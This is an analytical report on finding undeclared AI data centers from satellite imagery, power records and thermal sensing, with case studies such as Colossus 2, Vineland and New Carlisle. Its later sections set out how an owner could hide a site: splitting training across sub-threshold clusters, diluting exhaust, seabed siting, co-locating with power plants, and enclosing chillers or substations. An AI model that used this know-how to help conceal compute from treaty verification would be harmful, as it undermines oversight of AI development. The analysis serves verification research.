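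Evidence since then suggests that analysts can estimate power from imagery. At Colossus 2, estimates based on the chillers came within about 16 percent of the figure derived from SpaceX's filing. Heim and Pilz are still right about the chips, which affects searching for data centers as well as measuring them. Scher and Thiergart think satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from those that do other work. In 2023, Pilz and Heim estimated with 70 percent confidence that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, and warned that this was probably an undercount. A searcher who found every large data center would still have to rule out hundreds that do other work.

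### Joshua Clymer's classifier

Attempts to automate the search go back at least a decade. For the thesis *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery* (South Dakota State University, 2016), Buskirk trained support vector machines, programs that learn from examples to separate two classes. The thesis is catalogued under Landsat, a family of American satellites whose standard pixels are 30 meters across, so a building of 2,000 square meters covers about two pixels.

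In 2025 the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer built a newer classifier, a program that judges whether a site is a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it identified all the test sites above 10 MW. It missed all four test sites below 10 MW (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). A note in the data describes the smallest as a small university cluster.

This is encouraging for anyone looking for large sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites were in the test. At 95 percent confidence, if the classifier found ten out of ten, its true detection rate could be as low as 74 percent, while if it found a hundred out of a hundred, the rate would be at least 97 percent. The four misses are also consistent with a range of detection rates, since a program that finds half of all small sites would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen.

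The largest site that the classifier missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample had no sites between that and 10 MW, so the test doesn't establish that detection starts to fail at 10 MW. The limit could be anywhere in that range, or there may be no sharp limit.

More seriously, Koopmanschap and Barten don't report the false positive rate, the share of ordinary buildings that the classifier wrongly labels as data centers. They don't describe the training images either. A program that flagged every building with a lot of outdoor equipment might also have found all the large sites and missed the small ones, but it would be useless for searching a country full of factories.

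Clymer also had to test the program on sites he already knew were data centers, so that he could score its answers. Sites that are easy to learn about may also be easier to recognize. As far as anyone knows, none of the owners had altered a building to mislead software. The test is decent evidence that a program can learn to recognize large commercial data centers, but much weaker evidence that it could find a secret site in a country where nobody can check its answers.

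Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their satellite detection threshold of 10,000 H100e, or about 10 MW, rests on this one analysis. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, also writes that satellites can readily detect facilities above about 10 MW, but cites Koopmanschap and Barten for the claim, so both papers rely on the same test.

### What shows at 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100e

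Koopmanschap and Barten also argue for the threshold without relying on the classifier. They start from the cooling equipment that a site of each size would normally use and consider how common that equipment is on other American buildings.

| Size (H100e) | Power | Usual cooling equipment | How common it is on US commercial buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Towers: 43% of buildings above 18,500 m², 3% of the rest |
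| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Central chillers of any kind: 3% of buildings, with 19% of floor space |
| 100 | 100 kW | Small air conditioners with outdoor condensers | Packaged air conditioners: 43% of buildings, with 58% of floor space |

A data center of 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square meters of floor, but its cooling equipment would usually serve a building at least nine times as large. Its towers would probably stand on the ground in a tall array, whereas an office block might have a small unit on the roof. Koopmanschap and Barten consider so much cooling equipment for such a small building unusual enough for an analyst to notice.

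The chillers at a 1,000 H100e site would look like those on hospitals, hotels, supermarkets and mid-size offices. A 100 H100e site would fit in a 12-meter shipping container with a few ordinary air conditioners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a site that small has no distinctive features for satellites to detect, and that drones would not find any either, despite their sharper images.

The argument is plausible, but the statistics support it less than they seem to. Parshall puts the number of commercial buildings in the United States at 5.9 million. Nearly all are smaller than 18,500 square meters, and the 3 percent of these with a cooling tower come to roughly 175,000 buildings. Looking for towers alone would leave a searcher with too many candidates, so the searcher would also have to measure each tower and compare its capacity with the size of the building. There is no published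 count of small buildings with 10 MW of cooling.

A 10 MW site doesn't need cooling towers. At Colossus 2, 119 air-cooled chillers provided about 200 MW of cooling, so six of the same kind would be enough. Six would be a lot for a building the size of a supermarket, but they would be less conspicuous beside a hospital or a factory.

These thresholds assume that the owner isn't hiding the site and that someone looks at the right image. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out deliberately hidden sites as large as 100,000 H100e. Epoch AI misses many sites of several times 10 MW because nobody has reported them and it doesn't know where to look.

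An owner could also stay under the threshold by dividing the work. Two of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set an upper limit of 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetic operations for training a model. Parshall calculates that doing this much training at one site in two years would take about 20,000 H100 chips, 32 MW and more than 5,000 square meters for chips and cooling. That is three times the power of the smallest site Koopmanschap and Barten consider detectable. The owner could instead use about twelve sites of 2,048 chips, each training its own copy of the model and periodically exchanging updates with the others. Each site would draw 3.3 MW, almost the same as the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed.

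Parshall proposes using inspections to find the hidden clusters. To keep a 3.3 MW cluster from standing out in electricity records, its owner would want to put it inside a business that already uses at least five times as much power. Fewer than a thousand sites in the United States use that much. Inspectors who visited 77 of them at random each year would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the twelve clusters within two years, assuming they never overlooked one during a visit. This could work for a government policing its own territory, but a foreign intelligence agency can't send inspectors to factories at random.

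### A hundred false alarms for every real site

Secret data centers would be rare, and this makes even a very accurate classifier unreliable as a search tool. Suppose that a country has a million candidate buildings and that ten of them are secret data centers. A classifier finds all ten and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others:

False alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Share of flagged buildings that are real = 10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

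If a country has a million candidate buildings and ten of them are undeclared data centers, a classifier that correctly rejects 999 of every 1,000 ordinary buildings will still produce about a hundred false alarms for each real site. A million candidates is a reasonable number for a large country. Parshall estimates that 943,000 American commercial buildings each use more than 25 kilowatts on average, which is about as much as a cluster of 16 H100 chips with its cooling.

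A thousand false alarms may be manageable, depending on how the searcher checks them. At $200 per image, sharp pictures of every flagged building would cost about $200,000, and an analyst who spent half an hour on each would need about 500 hours. A government could easily afford that, but many cases would stay unresolved because the analyst would be looking at the same features that caused the software's errors.

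Visits would settle most of the suspect cases. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues (2025) expect satellite and infrared images to be especially helpful when combined with inspections of suspect sites. A thousand visits would be a lot for a treaty partner to request, though not for a national inspectorate, since the American workplace safety agency carries out about 30,000 a year.

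The searcher can also reduce false alarms by starting with fewer candidates. If construction images showed that only 20,000 of the million buildings were both large and recent, and all ten secret sites were among them, the same classifier would raise 20 false alarms, or two per real site. This search would miss a secret data center in an old factory.

A second sensor can reduce the false alarms just as sharply, provided that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it recognizes 90 percent of real data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of other buildings. The searcher keeps only the buildings that both sensors flag. The last row shows what happens if the second sensor is wrong about 20 percent of the buildings that fooled the first:

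| | Real sites flagged | False alarms | False alarms per real site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images alone | 10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| With an independent second sensor | 9 | 10 | 1.1 |
| With a second sensor that makes similar mistakes | 9 | 200 | 22 |

In both cases the searcher loses one of the ten real sites.

Electricity records could serve as the second sensor. AI chips in heavy use draw nearly constant power day and night, while most businesses use much less when they are closed. Parshall measures this with the load factor, which is average power divided by peak power. In a sample of 796 metered buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 (0.8 percent) had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9, which is slightly better than the 1 percent in the example.

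Koopmanschap and Barten describe imagery and power records as independent, and expect the combination to narrow the list of candidates more than either could alone. It probably would, but the 0.8 percent figure is too optimistic for this purpose. It comes from a mixture of buildings, most of which the classifier would never have mistaken for data centers. The buildings it does mistake for data centers are likely to have a lot of cooling and electrical equipment, and many such buildings run around the clock. Koopmanschap and Barten's list of constant power users includes cold-storage warehouses, telephone exchanges, chip factories, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. The mines are especially hard to rule out because they are also buildings full of hot computers. The United States government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts. If most of these passed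 both tests, they would outnumber the ten real targets by about ten to one.

Power records come from the utility, and a government hiding its own data center would not let the utility share them. The records also miss sites that generate their own electricity. A satellite can take thermal images without anyone's permission, and they show a building's heat wherever its electricity comes from. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, since the chips inside run constantly and need constant cooling. A cryptocurrency mine might look the same, but a warehouse with a few idle chillers on its roof would not.

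## The heat a data center must release, and what thermal images show

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, because computing stores no energy and almost none leaves the site in any other form. A site drawing 100 MW therefore gives off about 100 MW of heat. The owner can choose where the heat goes and how warm the air or water is when it leaves, but can reduce the total only by using less power.

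The site needs a constant stream of air or water to carry the heat away, because the building and the ground can't absorb that much for long and the roof can't release it fast enough. In one year, 100 MW would warm a cube of granite more than 500 meters on each side by 10 °C. A 100 MW site might have a roof of 20,000 square meters, ten times the floor area that Koopmanschap and Barten give for 10 MW. Each square meter would have to shed 5,000 watts, about five times what strong midday sun delivers.

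### Three ways to remove 100 megawatts

The size of the stream depends on how much heat a cubic meter can carry:

Flow = heat ÷ (heat that warms one cubic meter by 1 °C × temperature rise)

Air carries very little. About 1,200 joules will warm a cubic meter of it by 1 °C, so if the air leaves 10 °C warmer than it came in:

100,000,000 W ÷ (1,206 J × 10) ≈ 8,300 m³ per second

At a low speed of 2.5 meters per second, that much air needs about 3,300 square meters of outlets, nearly half a soccer field, and a similar area of inlets. An owner can put the radiators and fans under a roof and release the air through slatted openings in the walls, which a satellite looking straight down would hardly see. But the openings must stay clear, and the outlets must be far enough from the inlets that the site doesn't draw in its own exhaust.

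Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin suggests the openings could be smaller. Its 172 fans, each 6.1 meters across, cover about 5,000 square meters. If they all serve the first building, which has 369 MW of IT power, each square meter of fan area removes at least 73 kilowatts, compared with 30 in the calculation above. The air must therefore move faster, warm more, or both; for example, it could move at 4 meters per second and warm by 15 °C. At Fairwater's rate, 100 MW would need about 1,400 square meters of openings.

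Water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as the same volume of air:

100,000,000 W ÷ (4,180,000 J × 10) ≈ 2.4 m³ per second

A pipe a little over 1.2 meters across can carry that at 2 meters per second. The owner could keep the pumps and heat exchangers indoors and bury the pipes, leaving nothing on the roof. Some working data centers that use river, sea or underground cooling already do without rooftop equipment. The site would still need an intake and an outfall, and it would warm the river or sea.

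Evaporation uses far less water than that, because turning a kilogram of water into vapor takes up about 2.4 million joules:

100,000,000 W ÷ 2,400,000 J ≈ 42 kg per second, or 3,600 m³ a day

That is about one and a half Olympic swimming pools of water a day. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* gives 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year for ordinary cooling towers, or about 2,700 cubic meters a day at 100 MW. This figure is lower, as expected for a yearly average, because data centers rarely run at full capacity.

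Cooling towers also need air to carry off the vapor, though much less than dry coolers do. At Google's Omaha site, each 5.5-meter-wide fan accounts for about 7.5 MW. At that rate, 100 MW would need 13 or 14 fans with a combined area of about 320 square meters. A building could hide the towers, but it would have to let out warm, damp air, which forms a visible cloud in cold weather.

| Route | Flow for 100 MW | What an owner can enclose | What remains |
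|---|---|---|---|
| Air, 10 °C warmer | 8,300 m³ per second | Radiators and fans | 1,400 to 3,300 m² of outlets, and similar inlets |
| River or sea water, 10 °C warmer | 2.4 m³ per second | Pumps, heat exchangers and pipes | An intake, an outfall and warmer water |
| Evaporation | 3,600 m³ of water a day | Towers and water pipes | About 320 m² of outlets, with damp air and sometimes visible vapor |

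All three flows grow in proportion to power. A 10 MW site that used air would need only 140 to 330 square meters of outlets, which an ordinary factory could plausibly have.

### Warm-water cooling and the chiller count

Heat flows by itself only from something warmer to something cooler. If the chips need water at 25 °C and the air outside is 30 °C, a radiator can't cool the water that far, so the site needs chillers to push the heat out. A site whose chips tolerate warmer water can do without chillers most of the time.

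Nvidia's Rubin generation of servers, introduced in 2026, accepts coolant at up to 45 °C. According to Nvidia, the coolant leaves the chip at about 55 °C, and liquid cools every component, so the servers have no fans. In Nvidia's reference design, dry coolers outside the building remove the heat, though some climates might still need chillers for perhaps 1 percent of the year. Nvidia is promoting its own product, but the physics is sound because coolant at 55 °C is warmer than outdoor air almost anywhere.

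Chillers can stay off in hotter weather when the cooling water is warmer. The technical blogger manishklach estimates that they must start at about 40 °C outdoors for Rubin's 45 °C water, and at about 28 °C for the 35 °C water that the previous generation uses. These estimates fit the general rule that a radiator needs air several degrees cooler than the water it returns.

Cooling the chips with warmer water lets dry coolers release the same heat into less air, because the air can leave hotter. On a 30 °C day, air passing over a radiator full of 55 °C water could warm by 20 °C instead of 10 °C, which would halve the required airflow and the area of the outlets. That would make the equipment somewhat easier to enclose.

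It also makes chiller counts less reliable. A new site could have no chillers and still use hundreds of megawatts. Another might have a full set of dry coolers and a full set of chillers for the hottest days, and an analyst who added the two together would count the same heat twice. A count of dry coolers is also harder to convert into megawatts, because the heat each one can remove is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between the water and the air. With water arriving at 55 °C, the same unit removes about twice as much heat on a 15 °C day as on a 35 °C day.

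Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers are easy to confuse, even close up. SynMax, which sells satellite and drone surveillance of energy projects, flew a thermal drone over the Stargate campus in Abilene. SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* quotes the developer, Crusoe, as saying that air-cooled chillers remove the heat, then calls the same equipment dry coolers. If a firm with drone pictures of a well-documented American site can mix up the terms, an analyst working from satellite images of a secretive country could easily choose the wrong formula.

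Analysts can still estimate power at warm-water sites from the cooling equipment, but they will have to count dry coolers as well as chillers and work out which units are running. A thermal image can sometimes show this, because an idle chiller is about the same temperature as its surroundings. An ordinary photograph can show it only if it catches a turning fan.

### What a thermal sensor measures

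The warmer a surface is, the more infrared radiation it gives off. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the total:

Radiated power per square meter = emissivity × 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> × temperature<sup>4</sup>

The temperature is in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. Emissivity is the radiation a surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature, so it lies between 0 and 1. Water, concrete and most paints have emissivities above 0.9, while that of bare polished metal can be below 0.1. A perfect emitter radiates 419 watts per square meter at 20 °C and 479 at 30 °C.

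An analyst can't tell from thermal brightness alone whether a surface is cool or just a poor emitter. A shiny metal roof can be hot and look cold, because it radiates little and reflects the cold sky. SatVu's satellites record a single infrared band, and UP42, which resells the images, lists their standard product as "surface brightness temperature," the temperature at which a perfect emitter would look equally bright. This measure is good for comparing similar surfaces, such as two rows of the same chillers, but is less reliable as an absolute temperature.

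The free Landsat data has a similar problem. *HeatMat* (2026), a simulation of city temperatures, produced a heat pattern close to that in a Landsat image of Detroit, but the absolute values differed. The paper attributes the difference to the Landsat image, which was not corrected for emissivity or the atmosphere.

Thermal satellites also measure the temperature of surfaces rather than air. *Satellite-derived Land Surface Temperatures Strongly Mischaracterise Urban Heat Hazard* (2025) makes this point about cities, where a roof or road can be at a very different temperature from the air people breathe. The distinction matters even more for an air-cooled data center, because its warm exhaust is nearly transparent at the wavelengths these sensors use. The sensors instead detect heat from the radiator coils, the fan housings and whatever else the exhaust warms.

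Only a tiny part of the heat leaves as radiation, which is what a thermal sensor detects. If the 3,300 square meters of outlets in the first calculation were 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, they would radiate about 60 extra watts per square meter, or 0.2 MW in total. The other 99.8 percent would leave in the air. An analyst therefore can't calculate a site's power from the radiation in an image without also knowing how much air was moving. A thermal image is much better evidence that a site is running than of how many megawatts it uses.

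The roof over an enclosed site may show very little heat. If the air is 35 °C under a well-insulated roof and 10 °C outside, and each square meter of the roof lets through 0.25 watts per degree of difference, about 6 watts per square meter would reach the outer surface and warm it by roughly half a degree. On a building like this, an analyst would do better to look at the vents. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that heat from the walls and roofs of data halls could be visible in thermal images, which may be true where the roofs are thin metal.

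### Pixel size and background

Landsat's thermal pixels are about 100 meters across and SatVu's are 3.5 meters across, so one Landsat pixel covers as much ground as about 800 SatVu pixels. Each pixel records a blend of everything inside it. The table shows what happens when a coarse pixel contains outlets 10 °C warmer than their surroundings. The 500-meter column is for MODIS, a NASA sensor that climate researchers often use.

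| Site | Warm area | 500 m pixel | 100 m pixel | 3.5 m pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | 3,300 m² | 0.13 °C | 3.3 °C | 10 °C in about 270 pixels |
| 10 MW | 330 m² | 0.01 °C | 0.3 °C | 10 °C in about 27 pixels |
| 1 MW | 33 m² | 0.001 °C | 0.03 °C | 10 °C in 2 or 3 pixels |

Background temperature differences can easily hide a rise of 3 °C. Andy Masley, a blogger who writes about AI and the environment, says that buildings and pavement are 20 to 35 °C warmer than grass on a sunny day. A large warehouse with nothing running inside could therefore look much hotter than the field next to it in a daytime Landsat image. The Detroit image in *HeatMat* was taken at 12:16 pm in late July, about the worst time to look for waste heat. The sun's effect fades at night, although concrete and asphalt stay warm for hours.

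Sharp thermal images cover little ground. Each SatVu scene covers 16 square kilometers, so imaging all of China once would take 600,000 scenes. Such images are better suited to checking places that analysts already suspect. Checking the thousand false alarms in the earlier example of an automated search would take at most about a thousand scenes. Night images could quickly rule out cold buildings, but a warm building might still be a factory running a night shift.

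### Warm and cold equipment at Rockdale, Vineland and Abilene

The best-known satellite image of this kind shows the Rockdale bitcoin mine, whose cooling problem is much like that of an AI data center. SatVu (2025) released it on December 16. The company says the image shows distinct heat from chillers, transformers and electrical yards, and distinguishes active parts of the site from dormant ones.

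The release describes the image as showing "near-real-time activity," but the image was about two years old. Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* says that SatVu most likely captured it in 2023, before its first satellite failed that December. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* also attributes the image to that satellite. The image's age doesn't affect what it shows about the sensor. However, SatVu didn't compare the warm and cold areas with the mine's power records, so its claim about which parts were active is untested. The mine's equipment was also in the open.

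A thermal drone survey in New Jersey contradicted an industry database that listed two buildings at Nebius's Vineland data center as operational. The database listed the first building, with a capacity of 50 MW, as operational since October 2025. SynMax surveyed it on March 9, 2026, and SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that rows of cooling units covered the roof and that all of them were cold. SynMax concluded that the building was not running. The second building was still a steel frame.

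An analyst with an ordinary satellite image of the first building would have counted the cooling units and estimated about 50 MW. That would have been a fair estimate of the power the building could eventually use, but its actual use was at or near zero. The lack of heat would also expose an unheated decoy.

SynMax sells these surveys and already suspected that the project was late. A single flight also can't rule out a small load, since a building running at a few percent of capacity on a cool day might need only some of its units. But the whole array was uniformly cold, which would be hard to explain if the building had been near full power.

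In Abilene, by contrast, all the cooling modules SynMax imaged at the first two buildings, which it lists at 120 MW each, were warm. The warmth shows that something inside was using a lot of power, but it isn't the "definitive evidence of live AI workloads" that SynMax calls it, because electric heaters would have produced the same picture. Engineers often use such heaters to test a new data center's cooling before the servers arrive. Crusoe's earlier announcement that the site was running does support SynMax's conclusion.

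A thermal image could probably also have shown whether Abilene's last four buildings were operating. Epoch AI at one stage recorded them as structurally complete and roofed, but not confirmed as operational.

Drones can fly close enough to image individual fans, whereas a satellite might miss a few running units among many idle ones.

### The few independent studies

Independent tests are scarce partly because the satellites are new. HotSat-1, the first commercial satellite to take sharp thermal images, worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*. Its replacement went into orbit on March 30, 2026. A third followed, and SatNews' *SatVu Releases HotSat-3 First Light Images as Thermal Demand Rises* (2026) reported its first pictures on December 7. Faleti's *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs* (2026)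 reports that another company, Hydrosat, is developing high-resolution thermal satellites for governments' own surveillance. Intelligence agencies may have had better sensors for years, but their capabilities are secret.

The most relevant independent trial involved a nuclear reactor. Stanford University researchers and students combined HotSat-1 images with ordinary satellite pictures and public information about suspected weapons sites. The work confirmed that a previously dormant North Korean reactor was likely operating, according to Stanford HAI's *Thermal Satellite Imagery for the Detection and Monitoring of Nuclear Weapons* (2024), the announcement of a talk about the project. The result is encouraging because North Korea doesn't allow visits and has strong reasons to conceal its activity. But the analysts already knew where the reactor was, and the announcement doesn't specify how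 much the thermal images contributed beyond the other evidence.

Analysts have since used the second satellite in a similar way. SatVu's *Hot or Not* (2026) reports that an outside firm, AllSource Analysis, found clear signs that a gas-liquefaction unit at the Golden Pass terminal in Texas was running. The finding is only partly independent because AllSource worked with SatVu, and AllSource also relied on other data. SatVu's *First light real insight* describes an image of a Cuban refinery taken before anyone had publicly acknowledged its restart. Both cases support using thermal images to tell whether a known plant is running. However, neither plant was hiding its equipment, and refineries and gas plants have parts far hotter than a data center's radiators.

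Only one independent study, a university poster by Friedland (2025), applies satellite heat data to a named data center. Friedland used Landsat 8 to examine the QTS Atlanta 1 site, found it visibly warmer than the surrounding infrastructure, and interpreted the difference as excess heat from the facility. A single comparison can't establish that, because a very large roof in the sun might be warmer than its surroundings even with the servers switched off. Friedland plans to follow several sites over time, which would be a better test.

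A much larger study, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Cambria and colleagues, 2026), appears at first to show that even coarse sensors can detect data centers. It combined MODIS temperatures from 2004 to 2024 with the locations of data centers outside dense cities, for a total of more than 6,000 data points. It found that the land surface was on average about 2 °C warmer after a data center opened than in the preceding years, and that a rise of 1 °C extended 4.5 kilometers from the site. The Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, notes that the study implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat.

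That explanation requires far too much heat. Masley estimates that an outdoor surface loses at least 10 watts per square meter for each degree it warms. A circle with a radius of 4.5 kilometers covers about 64 million square meters, so keeping it 1 °C warmer would take at least 640 MW of heat reaching the ground. Very few data centers use that much power, and most of their heat rises and blows away.

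New buildings and pavement are a more likely cause. If they are 20 °C warmer than the grass they replaced, 25,000 square meters of them would raise the average over a 500-meter pixel by 2 °C. Marinoni and colleagues didn't compare their sites with other kinds of construction, and a new shopping center might have produced much the same result. Masley can't explain why the temperature jumps in the month a site opens instead of climbing while builders work. The opening dates in the database may be imprecise, but that is a guess. The study is poor evidence that a satellite can pick out a data center's waste heat.

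### Ways to weaken the signal

An owner who understood these sensors could try to make the heat less noticeable without reducing it. The simplest idea is dilution, which means mixing the exhaust with more outside air so that it leaves at a lower temperature. At the same air speed, every reduction in temperature requires a proportionate increase in airflow and opening:

| Exhaust warmer by | Airflow for 100 MW | Outlets at 2.5 m/s |
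|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 8,300 m³ per second | 3,300 m² |
| 5 °C | 17,000 m³ per second | 6,600 m² |
| 2 °C | 41,000 m³ per second | 17,000 m² |
| 1 °C | 83,000 m³ per second | 33,000 m² |

With a rise of 2 °C, the outlets would be nearly as large as the whole floor of the building. The fans would also need more power, about 14 MW at a rise of 1 °C compared with 1.4 MW at 10 °C, assuming a pressure of 100 pascals and 60 percent efficiency. A large site could therefore weaken its signal by a factor of two or three, but would have trouble removing it. Even a 10 MW site would need 1,700 square meters of outlets to lower the rise to 2 °C, which is most of the roof of a supermarket-sized building.

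Dilution would also help less against coarse sensors than against sharp ones. Outlets covering 3,300 square meters and 10 °C warmer than their surroundings would warm one Landsat pixel by about 3.3 °C. Spreading the same total excess over 17,000 square meters at 2 °C would warm two neighboring pixels by about 1.7 °C each. Sunlit roofs would hide either signal from Landsat by day, so an owner would have to worry about sharp night images instead. Pointing the outlets sideways might do more than dilution, since the satellite detects little of the warm air itself, but the walls and ground beside the outlets would still warm up.

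Water dilutes the heat much more. If 100 MW of heat mixed completely into a river carrying 100 cubic meters per second, the river would warm by only 0.24 °C. A stream carrying 10 cubic meters per second would warm by 2.4 °C. Before it mixes, though, the discharge can be up to 10 °C warmer than the surrounding water, and a thermal sensor with 3.5-meter pixels could detect it if it reached the surface.

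Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, calculated how fast the sea must flow to hide such heat. They took 0.3 °C as the largest surface change that would go unnoticed, and considered a 200 MW cluster on the seabed, 100 meters wide, with its heat mixing through the top 10 meters of water:

200,000,000 W ÷ (4,000,000 J × 0.3 × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.17 meters per second

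Coastal currents are usually well above that, so they judge thermal detection unlikely in most open coastal water. By the same formula, 100 MW would need only half the current. In the calm water of a sheltered lake, however, they calculate that a 150 MW cluster would raise the temperature by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm surface layer doesn't mix with the cold water below.

The 0.3 °C limit may be too high to keep a plume hidden. It reflects how much sea temperatures naturally vary, but an analyst would compare neighboring patches of water in the same image and might notice a smaller difference if it appeared in the same place every time. Teague and colleagues point out that HotSat-2's single band can't give accurate sea temperatures, but an analyst needs only the contrast to see a plume.

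Satellites can detect warm discharges that are large enough. Teague and colleagues cite a 2006 study that used satellite infrared images to track warm water up to 100 kilometers from the outfall of South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant. The plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity, and reactors release roughly twice as much heat as electricity, so its discharge carried more than a hundred times the heat of a 100 MW data center. The discharge also entered the sea at the surface from a single point. The study therefore doesn't show whether a satellite could detect 100 MW of heat spread out at depth.

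The last option is to place the data center beside something that is already hot. A coal plant that generates 600 MW of electricity at 40 percent efficiency gives off about 900 MW of heat. A 100 MW data center next door would add 11 percent, which is less than the normal variation as the plant raises and lowers its output. Even an analyst who knew the plant's exact output would have to estimate its heat to within about 10 percent to detect the addition, and no published work suggests that thermal images can provide that accuracy.

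In Landsat images, a data center beside a power plant would often share a pixel with it. At 3.5-meter resolution, the two would appear as separate warm spots unless the data center released its heat through the plant's cooling towers or outfall. In that case, a thermal image would show only what an analyst expected to see at a power plant, and any sign of the data center would have to come from its buildings, its power lines or the pipes connecting it to the plant.

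## Working data centers with little visible equipment

Several commercial data centers already run with few or no cooling units in the open, and some have no visible data hall at all. Their owners wanted cheaper cooling, better security or a quick start, and had no reason to deceive anyone. The sites are still useful evidence, because a working building proves that its design can handle a certain amount of power, which a heat calculation can only suggest.

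### Amazon's halls without fans

The largest of these sites is Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* puts it at 1,037 MW of IT power in October 2026, across 18 buildings. As at many of its other data centers, Amazon cools the halls directly with air and has no chillers or cooling towers outside. Each of the first 16 buildings has about 57 MW, more than five times the size at which Koopmanschap and Barten expect cooling equipment to reveal a site.

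Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't work on these buildings, so it bases its estimates on air permits for the backup generators, satellite images of the construction and public statements. One of those statements provides a rough check on the estimates. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI counted seven buildings, totaling 398 MW, as open by then. That is about 71,000 chips per building and 800 watts per chip, including each chip's share of the other equipment, which is plausible.

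Backup generators are still visible around the buildings, as are roof chimneys that presumably let out the warm air. A 57 MW building would need 800 to 1,900 square meters of outlets by the previous section's calculation for air cooling, so the chimneys should be good targets for a thermal satellite. The land clearing, which Amazon began in February 2024, was also visible.

If a finished building has no visible fans, analysts can tell little from an ordinary image about whether it is running. Epoch AI usually assumes that a building opens about five months after its roof is complete, and adjusts the date if the generators look unfinished. That rule suits a company in a hurry to use its chips, but it would give the wrong date for a government that left a hall empty for a year, or that installed the chips early and the generators late.

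Amazon repeats the same building design, which makes up for some of the missing information. An analyst who knows from a permit that one building has 57 MW can assume a similar figure for matching buildings in other states. Analysts could not do this if a government varied its designs.

Epoch AI says AI data centers without obvious outdoor cooling are rare, and expects them to become less viable as more power goes into each rack. Amazon has concluded that cooling its own chips with air alone would take so much airflow that liquid is now cheaper, and its engineers have designed a system that brings liquid directly to the chip. The liquid could still pass its heat to air inside the building, but the newest halls at New Carlisle may already have outdoor cooling equipment. Epoch AI reports unfinished cooling units beside buildings 17 and 18, although it describes the campus in the same record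 as having no external cooling. Amazon plans 14 more buildings there by 2028, which would bring the site to 1,925 MW, and images of their construction should show whether it is adding outdoor cooling.

### Indoor chillers, covered substations and roof screens

Chillers are the easiest cooling machines to put indoors, and many data centers already do it. *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and colleagues, 2025) explains that a water-cooled chiller usually sits in a mechanical room with its pumps. Units of 15 MW are common in large data centers, and some reach 20 MW. At Colossus 2, xAI used 119 air-cooled chillers outdoors to provide about 200 MW of cooling. Between 10 and 14 large water-cooled chillers could provide the same cooling from one room.

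In this design, a cooling tower on the roof or next to the building still has to remove the data center's heat, along with the heat from the chillers' motors. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a typical efficiency of about seven units of heat moved for each unit of electricity, so 200 MW of cooling would send about 229 MW to the towers. Figures in the state permit for Google's Omaha site work out to about 7.5 MW per fan, and at that rate the towers would need about 30 large fans. An analyst would no longer see the chillers but could still see the towers, which are easier to recognize and count. To hide both, an owner would have to enclose the towers too, or release the heat into a river or the sea instead.

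Covered substations hide more of what an analyst needs. The Federation of American Scientists mentions heat and noise as reasons for putting a substation indoors. Some indoor substations contain gas-insulated switchgear, in which a dense gas between the live parts lets them sit much closer together than in open air. According to the Federation's analyst, the local utility's power station at Khazna's site in Ajman is inside a white-roofed rectangular building northwest of the data center. In an image from May 2024, before Khazna announced the project, the building looks like an ordinary industrial shed.

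A roof over the substation also prevents the size comparison that worked at Colossus. Compact switchgear makes the building's size a poor guide to its capacity. The incoming power lines would still show that the building handles high voltage, unless the owner buried them. An analyst could estimate the lines' capacity from their voltage and number of conductors, but the lines may also supply other customers.

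Zoning codes in many American towns require owners to screen rooftop machinery from the street, usually with a raised wall around the roof's edge or a slatted fence around the equipment. These screens do very little against satellites because they leave the top open to give chillers and cooling towers air. Even from a satellite looking 30 degrees away from vertical, a screen 3 meters tall hides a strip less than 2 meters wide behind it. The rules may be more useful as an excuse for hiding equipment. Where every factory and supermarket has a fence on its roof, one more attracts no attention, and an owner who also added a slatted cover could point to the zoning code to explain it. The cover would have to let through all the air that the machines need.

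### Halls inside Norwegian mountains

Two sites in Norway hide the data halls themselves. Lefdal Mine Datacenter opened in 2017 in a former mine on the west coast. According to Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month*, a 300-meter "avenue" inside the rock connects 14 "streets," where the servers stand in halls or large containers. Water at 8 °C from the nearby fjord removes the heat through heat exchangers. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* reports 75 underground halls, 120,000 square meters of floor space and a possible capacity of 200 MW.

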